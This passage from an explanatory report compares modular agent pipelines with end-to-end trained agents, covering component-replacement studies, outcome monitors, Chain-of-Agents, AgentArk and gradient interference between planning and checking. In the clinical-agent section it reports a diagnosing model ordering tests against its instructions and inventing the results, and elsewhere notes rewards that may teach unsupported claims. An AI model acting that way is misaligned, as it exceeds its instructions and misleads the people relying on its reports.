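where w† now means the best downstream model for whichever pair of upstream models it follows. The first bracket is the compatibility error. It can rise when u improves and v stays the same, as it did for the billing company's two verifiers. In one illustration by Wu and colleagues, two upstream models make opposite mistakes and the downstream model uses the disagreement to get every answer right. Replacing one of them with a flawless model removes the disagreement, and the downstream model gets worse.

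They then tested a system like those in self-driving cars. Two side-by-side cameras each take a picture, and an upstream model estimates how far each point shifts between the two images. This shift, the disparity, is large for near objects and small for distant ones. The system converts it to depth, which separate downstream models use to find cars and pedestrians. The old upstream model had learned to minimise depth errors, and the new one disparity errors. The new model reduced the average error on the upstream test, which measured disparity, from 1.28 to 1.21.

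The table gives the retrained detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The last column shows the scores when the detectors received the true disparities.

| Task and detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
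| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on near ones | 30.5 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on near ones | 44.1 | 46.1 | 62.2 |

The new model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that. Most cars are far away, so this upstream error gave the car detectors worse information where they needed it. Each detector lost only about one point, which chance could explain.

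The pedestrian result is larger and more surprising. Point-RCNN lost almost seven points, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new upstream model was better. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included distant pedestrians whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the detectors only on near pedestrians, the new upstream model helped both. The upstream change was an improvement for this task, but the downstream model couldn't use it until its training data changed too. Even then, Point-RCNN only returned to about its score with the old upstream model and the full training data.

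Replacing the old upstream model's output with true disparities raised every score by at least 18 points, so better upstream parts can improve results. Small improvements that shift errors from one kind of case to another are riskier.

### The best model for each job

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar failure with language models. They divided diagnosing abdominal pain into ordering tests, interpreting lab results and naming the disease. After trying eight models on about half of 2,400 real patient cases, they built an agent from the best model for each job: GPT-4o ordered the tests, GPT-4.1 interpreted them and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis.

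On the other half of the cases, this agent was right 67.7% of the time. The best of the 25 other combinations reached 77.4%, and the best single model doing all three jobs reached 75.6%. Comparing this agent with the best of 25 exaggerates the gap, but the agent beat only 2 of them.

The errors arose where one part handed over to the next. GPT-4o stopped before ordering essential tests in 7% of cases, compared with 2% for the test-ordering model in the best combination. When information was missing, the diagnosing model tried to order tests itself, against its instructions, and then invented the results. It did this in 14% of cases, compared with 0.4% in the best combination.

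Bedi and colleagues suggest that models from different families have incompatible styles of communication. Their data also support a simpler explanation, which is that they chose the test-ordering model by the wrong measure. They compared its coverage of recommended tests with the number of tests it ordered, which rewards ordering few. Across the systems they tried, this measure had almost no correlation with correct diagnoses. In Wu and colleagues' terms, this is an upstream error, because the measure used for one module rewarded something the next module didn't need. The models are old, but an operator that picks modules by their individual scores can still make this mistake.

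Components can interfere with each other even when none is replaced. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components around a small, eight-billion-parameter model. On questions that require several facts, tool use alone scored 0.233 on average over ten runs, and all five components together scored 0.177.

### Which part produced the gain?

When replacing a module helps, an operator will want to know whether the new module caused the improvement. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, reviewed 348 studies that replaced some decision-making part of an agent, such as the part that selects tools or decides when to intervene. They examined 94 records in detail, from 40 of these studies and two others. Only 33 of the records compare how well running agents completed their tasks with the old part and with the new one. Another 49 measure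 something narrower, such as whether the right tool was shortlisted, and 12 are diagnostics without a proper comparison.

Of the 33 task comparisons, 14 include an interval or a statistical test for the difference. Nine of these favour the replacement, one favours the old part, three are inconclusive, and one shows only that task completion didn't fall by more than a set margin. Zhang and Chang selected the records for their purpose and added some to check their own claims, so the counts don't show how often replacements succeed in general.

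Some of the records show the same pattern as the older systems. In a study of SchemaRouter, the setting that selected data fields more accurately (0.75 against 0.59) led to less accurate answers (0.56 against 0.71), although the agent chose the same tools in both settings.

To separate the contributions, Zhang and Chang distinguish the rule d that makes a decision from the response policy r that determines what follows from it. For a monitor, d decides when to warn the agent, and r determines what the warning contains and which actions it makes available. Let μ(d, r) be the average task result, with 0 for the old version and 1 for the new. The total gain is then

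μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀) = [μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)]

The first bracket is the rule effect and the second is the response effect. Suppose the billing company replaces a monitor and the text of its warnings, and runs each combination on 100 tasks.

| | Old warning text | New warning text |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 50 completed | 55 completed |
| New monitor | 52 completed | 70 completed |

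The total gain is 20 tasks. With the text changed first, as in the formula, the new text contributes 5 and the new monitor 15. With the monitor changed first, the monitor contributes 2 and the text 18. Thirteen of the 20 tasks depend on having both changes. If the modules didn't affect each other, the order would make no difference. A company that tested only old with old and new with new would learn only the total gain. Zhang and Chang could confirm that the response policy had stayed the same in only nine of the 33 task comparisons.

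*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a system that catches silent failures, such as a tool returning a negative price or an old error page in the expected format. A detector compares each tool result with rules learned from earlier runs. When a result breaks a rule, the agent receives a note that names the problem and lists tools it could use to recover, but it can ignore the note. The researchers injected faults into 80 workflows and ran four models on each. The agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 (28.1%) with it.

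Further tests covered 57 other workflows with two models, giving 114 runs for each version. Zhang and Chang conclude from them that the list of recovery tools in the warnings produced the gain that the tests could detect. When the agent received a warning at every step, it completed 43 runs if the warning included the list and 30 if it did not. The detector's timing made no detectable difference, as agents completed 33 runs when it chose the moment and 32 when the same number of warnings came at other moments. However, the test could easily have missed a timing effect smaller than about 18 points. Nobody has yet tested whether the detector is better at choosing which runs to warn in than a simpler rule that gives equally many warnings.

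An operator can't work out the detector's share of the total gain by subtracting the effect of the list, because the two experiments used different workflows and different rules for when to warn. Swapping only the detector was also difficult. When Panthi and Abdelfattah replaced it with a simpler one that checks only the format of results, the content of the notes changed too. Of the original detector's notes, 92% listed more than one recovery action, compared with 12% for the simpler detector. Completed runs fell from 25 to 21 of 80, a difference too small to be conclusive.

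Replacing a module can also change what another module is worth. Zhang and Chang express the net benefit of an intervention as the failures it rescues minus the successes it spoils. If the agent would fail a share f of its tasks, and the intervention rescues a share s of those failures and spoils a share h of the successes, the benefit is

f·s − (1 − f)·h

Suppose a critic turns 30% of failures into successes and 10% of successes into failures. With an executor that fails half its tasks, the critic raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. With a better executor that fails only a fifth, and the same two rates, the critic lowers it by 2 points. The rates may well change with the executor, so the company would have to measure them again. The results for *Outcome Monitors* fit this pattern, with gains of 15 to 28 points where injected faults stopped nearly all runs and about 6 points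 at most where most runs succeeded anyway.

### A perfect part that changed nothing

A replacement can also appear useless because a later part discards what it contributes. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) gives an example from an agent that contains no language model. The agent divides money among ten assets in a simulated market that switches between growth, stagnation and crisis. A detector estimates the market's current state, a generator produces scenarios of future returns for that state, and an allocator chooses the investments. Because the market is simulated, its true state is known, and Alzahrani could replace a part with a perfect version.

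The detector was poor and missed many crises. Yet giving the generator the true market state instead of the detector's estimate changed the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) by only +0.041 ± 0.153 over 16 paired runs, an interval that easily includes zero.

The reason is that the generator removed most of the information about the state before it reached the allocator. Average returns in growth and in crisis differed by 3.13 percentage points, but the generator's scenarios reproduced only 0.90 points (29%) of that difference, even when it received the true state. When Alzahrani bypassed the generator and gave the allocator scenarios drawn from clean history for the true state, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.47 to 1.14, so the allocator could use the information when it was available.

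From the first experiment alone, a developer might have concluded that the detector didn't matter and stopped working on it. Alzahrani calls the question "unresolved", because a better detector might help once the generator passes the signal on, and nobody tested that combination. A positive result from replacing a part is therefore more informative than a null result. The billing company could make the same mistake with a planner that names every piece of code that a change affects. If the executor's prompt includes only the title of each step, the better plans will have no effect, and the company may go back to the cheaper planner without checking the prompt.

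### Coupled through outputs, but still separate

In all these systems, separate modules are coupled because one uses another's output. An operator therefore can't predict the effect of a new module from that module's own score, and has to test the whole agent again after each replacement. The operator may also have to change two modules together, as with the pedestrian detectors and their training data.

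Coupling of this kind leaves the parts themselves intact, and in both studies people could inspect what passed between them. Nushi and colleagues could discover the effect of the word "computer" because one part passed a readable word list to the next, and they could edit the list and rerun the rest of the system. They say their method requires clear boundaries between parts and human-readable inputs and outputs. The complete set of repairs cost them $1,850. Bedi and colleagues found the missing tests by examining what each model had requested and received.

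The billing company can also roll back a planner despite the coupling, because the new planner never changed the executor's weights. It has to restore the old prompts too, along with the earlier version of any module that a developer retrained to suit the new planner. When the same weights do both the planning and the checking, the company can't restore the planner alone and has to roll back the whole model.

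## Why and how were these functions trained into a single model?

Developers began training planning, acting and checking into one set of weights because they expected these functions to work better together if trained jointly. Researchers had made this argument about neural networks years before anyone built agents from language models.

### Software 2.0

In November 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, published an essay called "Software 2.0". He used "Software 1.0" to mean ordinary code, in which a programmer writes explicit instructions, and "Software 2.0" to mean the weights of a neural network. Nobody writes these weights by hand, because a typical network of that time had millions of them. In a passage quoted in *Data ex machina* (Boykis, 2017), Karpathy explained that the programmer instead specifies how the program should behave, for example with a dataset of inputs and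 correct outputs, and a computer searches for a program that fits. He expected this approach to spread because, for many real problems, collecting the data is much easier than writing the program.

By this test, the rounding rule for refunds belongs in ordinary code. Planning the repair is a good task for a model to learn, because a developer can collect plans that worked.

The programmer's job changes as a result. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) quoted the essay's prediction that many programmers would collect, clean and label data instead of maintaining complex code. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), a set of notes on a later lecture by Karpathy, describes a division of work between people who label data and people who maintain the tools that find mislabelled examples and flag disagreements between labellers.

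One advantage Karpathy listed is that developers can connect two neural networks that were trained separately and continue training them as one. In ordinary software, parts communicate through fixed interfaces, and improving one part does not adjust the others. When two networks are trained together, backpropagation calculates how each weight in both networks affected an error, so training can correct both. In the self-driving system that Wu and colleagues studied, joint training could have used the pedestrian detector's mistakes to adjust the model that estimated distance, making it accurate where pedestrian detection depended on it.

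Language processing had a similar history. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) discusses the pipelines common before 2018, which had separate modules for splitting text into sentences, tagging parts of speech and parsing grammar. Given enough data and parameters, a single network trained end to end performed better because training could assign credit for an improvement across all its layers. The same passage describes the loss of modularity as another obstacle to interpreting the system's decisions.

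However, *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports experiments in which joint training failed even for fairly small systems, because the network's structure or the task created couplings between modules. Joint training by backpropagation also requires every module to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in a weight produces a small, calculable change in the result. An agent that runs commands and edits files doesn't meet this condition, because backpropagation can't pass through a test suite. Developers of agents therefore needed reinforcement learning, which only requires a score for what the agent did.

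Karpathy admitted several drawbacks in his essay. Large trained networks work well, but it is very hard to tell how, so people may have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. The networks can also fail in unintuitive ways, or fail silently, for example by adopting biases in their training data. Boykis thought Karpathy still underestimated the role of human judgement. She listed six steps in building a network, from collecting data to evaluating the result, and argued that a computer could take over only two of them, designing the network and training it.

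In a 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy recalled that as a neural network in Tesla's driver-assistance system took over jobs such as combining images from different cameras and moments, the team deleted much of the code that had done them. But he also added a third kind of software to his earlier scheme, Software 3.0, which consists of prompts written in English, and advised new programmers to become fluent in all three because each has advantages. *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) likewise describes the outcome as a hybrid in which language models write ordinary code, rather than a complete replacement of code by weights.

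### The case against hand-built pipelines

The engineers who wanted to replace agent pipelines had more practical complaints. Sang and colleagues call pipelines rigid and brittle, because they follow a script and adapt badly to circumstances its author didn't foresee. Suppose the billing agent's script is to plan, edit and test, and the refund test fails because a test database is missing. Editing the rounding code won't help, and the script has no step for repairing the database. An engineer has to add that step, and another for each new kind of failure the script doesn't cover.

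Messages between agents also cost money. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which describes training one model on debates between several, points out that computation can grow with the square of the number of agents if every agent reads every other. Five agents then read 20 messages per round, and ten read 90. These messages can correct an error, but they can also spread it. If one agent invents a requirement for sales tax, for example, the others may build on it.

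Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) add in *Chain-of-Agents* that a pipeline needs new prompts and workflows for each new kind of task, and that it doesn't learn from data. After 1,000 failed repairs, the billing pipeline is no better unless someone studies the failures and changes it. They also say that most of the underlying models were never trained to work with several agents and tools, and depend on prompts to do it. This is a weaker reason to merge the parts, since a developer could train the models for their roles and still keep them separate.

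Research agents, which search the web and write reports, were among the first products to move away from pipelines. According to Sang and colleagues, Google introduced the first agent called Deep Research, and its early versions used a carefully engineered pipeline to manage the searches and write the report. OpenAI released its own deep research agent in February 2025. In the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, its product leads, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, contrasted end-to-end training with "rigid operational graphs", which are workflows that fix the order of steps in advance.

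Deep research grew out of OpenAI's work on reasoning models. The team had seen that training on mathematics, science and code also helped in other areas. Fulford explained in Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford* that the team then wondered what would happen if it trained directly on tasks that users do every day. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* reports that reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks taught the model to plan steps, carry them out, and backtrack when it found something unexpected.

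*SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) classes this agent and Kimi-Researcher, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as single-agent systems. It also suggests that research was a suitable place to start because a research agent can usually search, read and calculate in any order, while an agent that sends email or operates a computer often can't undo a step. When the order is flexible, a fixed script is less useful and the model's own planning is more useful.

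OpenAI still used a separate verifier during training. According to its system card, *Deep research*, some tasks had known answers and others came with a rubric, and another model graded the responses against them. A company that buys the finished agent gets the habits this grader rewarded but can't inspect or replace the grader. If the grader accepted plausible claims without checking the evidence, the agent may have learned to make unsupported ones. Sang and colleagues warn that outcome rewards may amplify hallucinations, or invented facts, in this way, and that qualities such as insight are hard to turn into a reward. They also acknowledge that pipelines are modular and somewhat interpretable.

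*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) calls it impractical to train an entire stack of planner, coordinator and executors end to end, so most projects that year trained a single planner connected to tools for searching, browsing and running code.

### Turning several agents into one model

Chain-of-Agents gives an unusually complete public account of the conversion. A team at the Chinese electronics company OPPO started with OAgents, an open-source system of several agents, and trained single models to reproduce its work. Each model can take on four reasoning roles, which coordinate the task, plan, reflect on results and verify them. Other roles search the web, read pages or write and run code.

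The team first recorded runs of OAgents, storing the state of the task, the active agent and the result at each step. It then rewrote each run as one continuous text, with tags marking where each thought, tool call, observation, reflection or answer begins and ends. Recorded this way, a run of the billing agents would show the planner's four steps, the executor's edit and the critic's warning about sales tax one after another, as if a single writer had produced them all.

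Li and colleagues then filtered the records. They removed runs with fewer than five interactions between agents and tools, because these tasks were too easy, and runs with wrong answers, redundant tool inputs or ignored instructions. They kept fewer of the search runs in which no agent reflected on its work, and removed all such runs for mathematics and code. They also increased the share of search runs in which a checking agent rated an answer's credibility as low and the system then corrected the answer.

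These filters partly determine how often the finished model checks its work. An operator of OAgents could set this by changing the workflow.

The model then learned to imitate the filtered runs. Let q be the question, τ (tau) the recorded run, τ_t its piece of text at position t, and τ_<t everything before that position. O is the set of positions that contain observations, such as search results. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

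L(θ) = −Σ_{t∉O} log π_θ(τ_t | τ_<t, q)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the text that came next in the record. A position where that probability is 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one where it is 0.9 adds 0.11. The sum leaves out observations because they come from the outside world, and the model shouldn't learn to write its own search results. It includes the planning, tool calls and reflection, so training on any of them updates the same θ.

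For web research, the team trained the model on 7,607 recorded runs averaging about seven steps, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on 10,427 other questions. To find questions that required tools, the team had a larger model try each one 32 times without tools and discarded those it answered correctly more than 30% of the time. The reward was 1 if a judge model accepted the final answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the model was rewarded only if its program passed every test and it formatted its tool calls correctly. Neither reward gave separate credit for a good plan or a useful check.

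The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model. GAIA consists of questions that require several steps and tools, BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts, and HLE consists of difficult academic questions.

| Test | Original model, no tools | After imitation | After reinforcement | OAgents with GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 6.8% | 50.5% | 55.3% | 58.3% | 67.4% |
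| BrowseComp | 0.6% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| HLE | 5.4% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 26.6% |

The first jump overstates what the model learned from imitation, because the original model had no tools. The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to interpret. It added about five correct answers on the 103 GAIA questions and raised the related code model's average on five mathematics tests from 60.0% to 78.0%.

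OAgents with GPT-4.1 still scored slightly higher than the merged model on all three tests, by about three questions on GAIA. We can't tell how much of this gap came from merging the agents, because the underlying models were different. An operator of OAgents can also replace GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7, while an operator of the merged model can't make such a change. Li and colleagues list a GAIA score of 66.7% for OAgents with Claude 3.7, although possibly on a different set of questions.

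How much the recorded roles helped is also uncertain. WebSailor, an agent trained from the same original model in the simpler ReAct pattern, scored 46.6% on GAIA after imitation and 53.2% after all its training. Chain-of-Agents therefore led by about four questions after imitation and two at the end, and the two agents' training data also differed. A cleaner test would train two models on the same tasks, one with the planning and checking roles in the record and one without.

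The saving in cost was much larger. The merged model used 84.6% fewer tokens than a traditional multi-agent system. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. The comparison used only ten GAIA questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even a 60% saving would be attractive. The speed improvements that Li and colleagues report are over methods other than OAgents.

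The paper doesn't discuss the loss of replaceable parts as a drawback, but one of its experiments shows a practical consequence. The researchers gave the web model two tools it hadn't seen in training, one for running Python and one for inspecting images. It called them at the right moments, but in the vast majority of cases the task failed because it got the format wrong, for example by leaving out the marks required around a block of code. The code model, which had been trained under strict formatting rules, used unfamiliar tools correctly on the first attempt.

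In Aider's architect mode, an operator could have given the formatting to another model. With the merged web model, an operator could write a small program that repairs the format before the tool runs, which would probably be enough to fix missing marks around code. If the model had learned to stop searching too early, that would be harder to fix from outside the model.

An external judge model that chose among the merged model's three attempts at each GAIA question raised the score only from 55.3% to 57.3%. A perfect judge would have reached 69.9%, because at least one attempt was right for that share of the questions.

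### Distilling a debate without its roles

In AgentArk, Luo, Jin and colleagues instead wanted to keep the habits of reasoning that a discussion encourages and discard the roles. They cite other researchers' finding that removing or disturbing the structure of a multi-agent system often reduces its performance only slightly, and conclude that most of the value lies in how the agents reason.

In their main experiments, five copies of one model debate a problem. Each writes out its reasoning, reads what the others wrote in the previous round, and revises its answer. The researchers check the final answer against the known one and prefer records in which an agent started with a mistake and corrected it after criticism. This selects for exchanges like the one where the billing agent's critic points out the shared rounding function and the executor moves its edit.

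They then compared three ways of training a smaller model on the records. In the simplest, the smaller model learns to imitate the reasoning and final answer. In the next, another model extracts up to three correct but different solutions to each problem for the smaller model to learn from. The most elaborate method trains a process reward model to score individual steps of reasoning, then uses the scores for reinforcement learning. This gives the smaller model more specific guidance than the outcome reward in Chain-of-Agents, but the quality of the guidance depends on how well the reward model scores the steps.

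Across 120 experiments, the trained models improved on a single untrained agent by 4.8% on average but did slightly worse than the full debate. Average gains were 4–6% on tests similar to their training data and 1–3% on other tests. Training with the process reward model was the most reliable method. Recorded debates between 10 or 20 agents helped an eight-billion-parameter student a little, but a 0.6-billion-parameter student gained nothing and sometimes got worse.

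Some of the gains were small. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the process reward method added 1.62 percentage points, compared with 0.99 when the model learned from its own attempts without debate. The debate may therefore have contributed only about 0.6 points. The eight-billion-parameter student trained on records from AgentVerse, another multi-agent system, barely changed on the same test, going from 88.17% to 88.53%.

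The clearest change was in how the student models wrote. Another language model rated samples of their reasoning. With the process reward method, the score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to 4.07. The score for finding errors rose less, from 1.97 to 2.78, and the method based on several solutions scored slightly higher, at 2.91. These scores are weak evidence that the checking works, because a model can learn to write "let me check this" more quickly than it learns to find the mistake.

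AgentArk covers only reasoning problems and leaves tool use for future work. The paper lists its limited range of tests and training methods as its main limitations, but training the debate into one model also removes a record that an operator might want. The debate leaves five separate lines of reasoning, which show who objected to what and who changed position. The trained model gives only one, without even the role tags of Chain-of-Agents. If it overlooks sales tax, the company has no dissenting agent's message to check.

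### Planning and checking that nobody demonstrated

Both projects needed other agents to demonstrate the work first. Long tasks take a lot of effort to demonstrate, and Sang and colleagues consider it often practically infeasible for people to write out everything an agent should do, such as every search, dead end and revision behind a research report. Scoring the result often takes much less effort, and a model that learns from scores may find a strategy that no demonstrator would have shown it.

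A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the mechanism easy to follow. The model attempts the same task several times. If attempt i receives reward R_i, and the rewards in the group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of that attempt is

A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

Training makes the text of attempts more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of a model's eight attempts to repair the billing code pass the full test suite, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure has one of about −0.58.

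Suppose also that in both successful attempts, but only one of the failed ones, the model searched for other code that uses the rounding function before editing the function. Nobody rewarded the search itself, but the updates will tend to make it more likely. Over thousands of tasks, the same process can strengthen the habits of planning, running the tests before stopping, and undoing an edit that broke something. It can also strengthen a useless habit that happens to occur in successful runs, although that should average out if the tasks are varied enough.

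If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is why Chain-of-Agents discarded code problems that a smaller version of its model solved in eight out of eight attempts, and some mathematics problems that another model failed 16 times in a row.

DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, is the best-known early case. DeepSeek trained a preliminary version, R1-Zero, using GRPO with rewards for correct answers and a required format, but no demonstrations of reasoning. DeepSeek reported that the model began to write longer solutions, reconsider earlier steps and try alternatives. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people plan and correct themselves, so the rewards probably strengthened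 weak existing tendencies.

DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. This happened because the reward for correct answers did not depend on readability. For the released model, the company trained on a small set of readable examples before reinforcement learning. A developer that wants a readable plan may therefore have to train for one separately.

Reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks spread quickly. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison, Karpathy wrote that it gave so much capability for its cost that it used computing power intended for earlier stages of training. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, explains that a model can learn complex problem-solving from answers labeled only as correct or incorrect, mostly in mathematics and code so far.

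Karpathy connected this with his original essay, proposing in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that the best predictor of what Software 2.0 can learn is whether a task is verifiable. The developer must be able to restart the task, run many attempts efficiently, and reward each one automatically. The billing repair meets all three conditions, because a program can restore the old files, run hundreds of copies and apply the test suite each time. Judging whether a refund policy treats customers fairly can't be rewarded automatically. By this argument, a billing agent may learn to plan and check code repairs much better than policy decisions. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach) summarises a 2026 version of his ideas, in which people still have to understand the goal, set the design and check the result.

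By 2026 some developers were also training models to decide when planning and tools are worthwhile. Reasoning models tend to think too long about simple questions, and agents tend to call tools needlessly. *A²FM*, a paper at that year's ICLR machine-learning conference, addresses both problems. Its model first learns to choose whether to answer at once, reason, or act with tools. It then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward that includes both the accuracy and the cost of the run. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 13.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 11.1% for the Chain-of-Agents model of the same size.

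With a reward of this kind, the developer also decides how much each additional check lowers the reward. Suppose a check lowers it by 0.02 points and prevents a failed run one time in a hundred. If a successful run earns one point, adding the check reduces the average reward by 0.01 points, so training will discourage it. The billing company might still be willing to pay for that check, because a wrong refund costs it far more than a few tokens.

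## What does training the functions together do to the boundaries between them?

When one model both plans and criticises, a training step that improves planning also changes weights the model uses for criticism. This coupling through shared weights changes the critic itself, unlike coupling through outputs, which changes only what the critic receives.

### One step of training

A loss is a number that falls as a model gets better at something. Its gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Let L_planner and L_critic be the losses for planning and criticism, both calculated with the same weights θ. A developer who trains only the planning moves the weights a small distance against the planner's gradient:

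θ′ = θ − η ∇L_planner

Here η (eta) is the step size and ∇ stands for the gradient. If the step is small, the critic's loss changes by approximately its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

L_critic(θ′) − L_critic(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_critic · ∇L_planner

The dot means that we multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add the results.

Training one function can help or harm another that shares its weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, the planning gradient is (1, 2), the criticism gradient is (−2, 0.5), and the learning rate η is 0.1. A training step on planning lowers the planning loss by about 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. The dot product of the two gradients is 1 × (−2) + 2 × 0.5 = −1, so the same step raises the critic's loss by about 0.1, even though it used no examples of criticism. If the criticism gradient had been (2, 0.5), the dot product would have been 3,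 and the step would have lowered the critic's loss by about 0.3.

If the planner and the critic each have two weights of their own, the gradients become (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −2, 0.5). Their dot product is zero whatever the nonzero entries are, so the planner and critic can affect each other only through their outputs. Some designs share some weights and separate the rest. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes one model that writes a formal planning specification, judges it and edits it. About 95% of its weights serve all three roles, and each role has a small set of its own. The dot product of two roles' gradients then has terms only for the shared weights.

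The formula is a standard first-order approximation. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used the same reasoning to study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full derivation. If the model takes one step on example u, the log-probabilities of its possible outputs on example o change by

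Δ log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

G is the gap between the model's prediction on u and the target, so a larger G means a stronger update. K measures how similar the two examples are to the model, by comparing how its raw scores on each depend on the weights. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to one. Training on a plan will therefore affect a critique most when the model processes the two in similar ways, whether or not a person would call them similar. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

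The approximation ignores terms of order η², which are negligible in one small step, though Ren accepts that they can matter over a long training run. Many developers also use training methods that rescale the step for each weight. With those methods, the critic's gradient has to be multiplied by the actual step instead of the planner's raw gradient.

### What researchers found when they measured the gradients

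The formula gives the size of the effect only if we know the gradients, and few researchers have measured them inside a working agent. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, measured them in small models that answer questions by searching for documents. They calculated separate gradients for the tokens in which the model reasons and the tokens in which it calls the search tool. Gradients of the same kind pointed in similar directions from one run to another, but the reasoning and tool-use gradients were nearly at right angles, so their dot product was close to zero.

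By the formula, the two skills should hardly have interfered with each other, but training them jointly did worse than training each in its own small set of added weights. With a three-billion-parameter model, the average score on seven sets of questions was 0.336 for joint training and 0.399 for separate weights. A single set of added weights with the same total capacity did about as well as ordinary joint training, so the advantage of separate weights didn't come from having more weights to train.

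Li and colleagues explain that averaging the two gradients gives a compromise direction that is best for neither skill. This explanation seems incomplete. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a step along their sum lowers each loss by as much as a separate step would. The compromise slows progress only if the training method also limits step length, in which case each skill makes about 71% as much progress. The rest of the damage may come from higher-order terms missing from the formula, or from interactions that build up over many steps.

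The researchers also estimated the interaction for each question, using versions of the model in which only one kind of token had changed the weights. The interaction was mostly negative, especially on questions that the model could answer with either skill alone. Positive interactions were concentrated on questions that needed both skills, so joint training helped on some of the hardest questions, a benefit that the average does not show.

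A product near zero can also result from effects that cancel. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that the gradients for mathematics and question answering looked unrelated throughout training when compared across the whole model, although the model later got worse at mathematics. When the researchers compared the gradients one component at a time, some components showed consistent conflict and others consistent agreement. They treat this only as a hint about where the interference arises, because each comparison covers a single moment in training and a fairly large component.

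Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that jointly trained skills can coexist. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, they trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code in sequence. One version learned by imitating correct answers, and the other by reinforcement learning with GRPO.

| Accuracy after training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
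|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Imitation, one subject after another | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| Reinforcement, one subject after another | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

Zhu and colleagues report that training by imitation made the model worse at all four subjects, including those it had just been trained on. Accuracy fell by 23.1% on average, mostly because it fell by more than two-thirds in logic. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy in every subject, by 24.9% on average.

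Their explanation starts with how GRPO scores attempts. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so anything all the attempts have in common cancels out, and the model learns only from their differences. Imitation has no such cancellation, so the model learns everything in the demonstration, including its style, and this changes many of the same weights whatever the subject. Imitation changed the weights more than 200 times as much as reinforcement learning did. Its changes for different subjects also overlapped, while those from reinforcement learning were almost exactly at right angles to each other.

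Even so, the subjects affected each other. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%. The mathematics change can alter science performance even when it is at right angles to the science change, because the formula multiplies one skill's change by the other skill's current gradient, not by its change.

Subjects are also different from functions, and nobody in this experiment measured whether better planning came with worse checking. But if the pattern carries over to agents, the first stage of training in a project like Chain-of-Agents, when the model imitates recorded runs, should cause more interference than the reinforcement learning that follows.

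### One score for every role

The worked example gave planning and criticism separate losses, but training with an outcome reward doesn't divide them. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a run. If a successful billing repair included a bad edit to the shared rounding function and a later revert, training would reinforce the edit and the revert equally.

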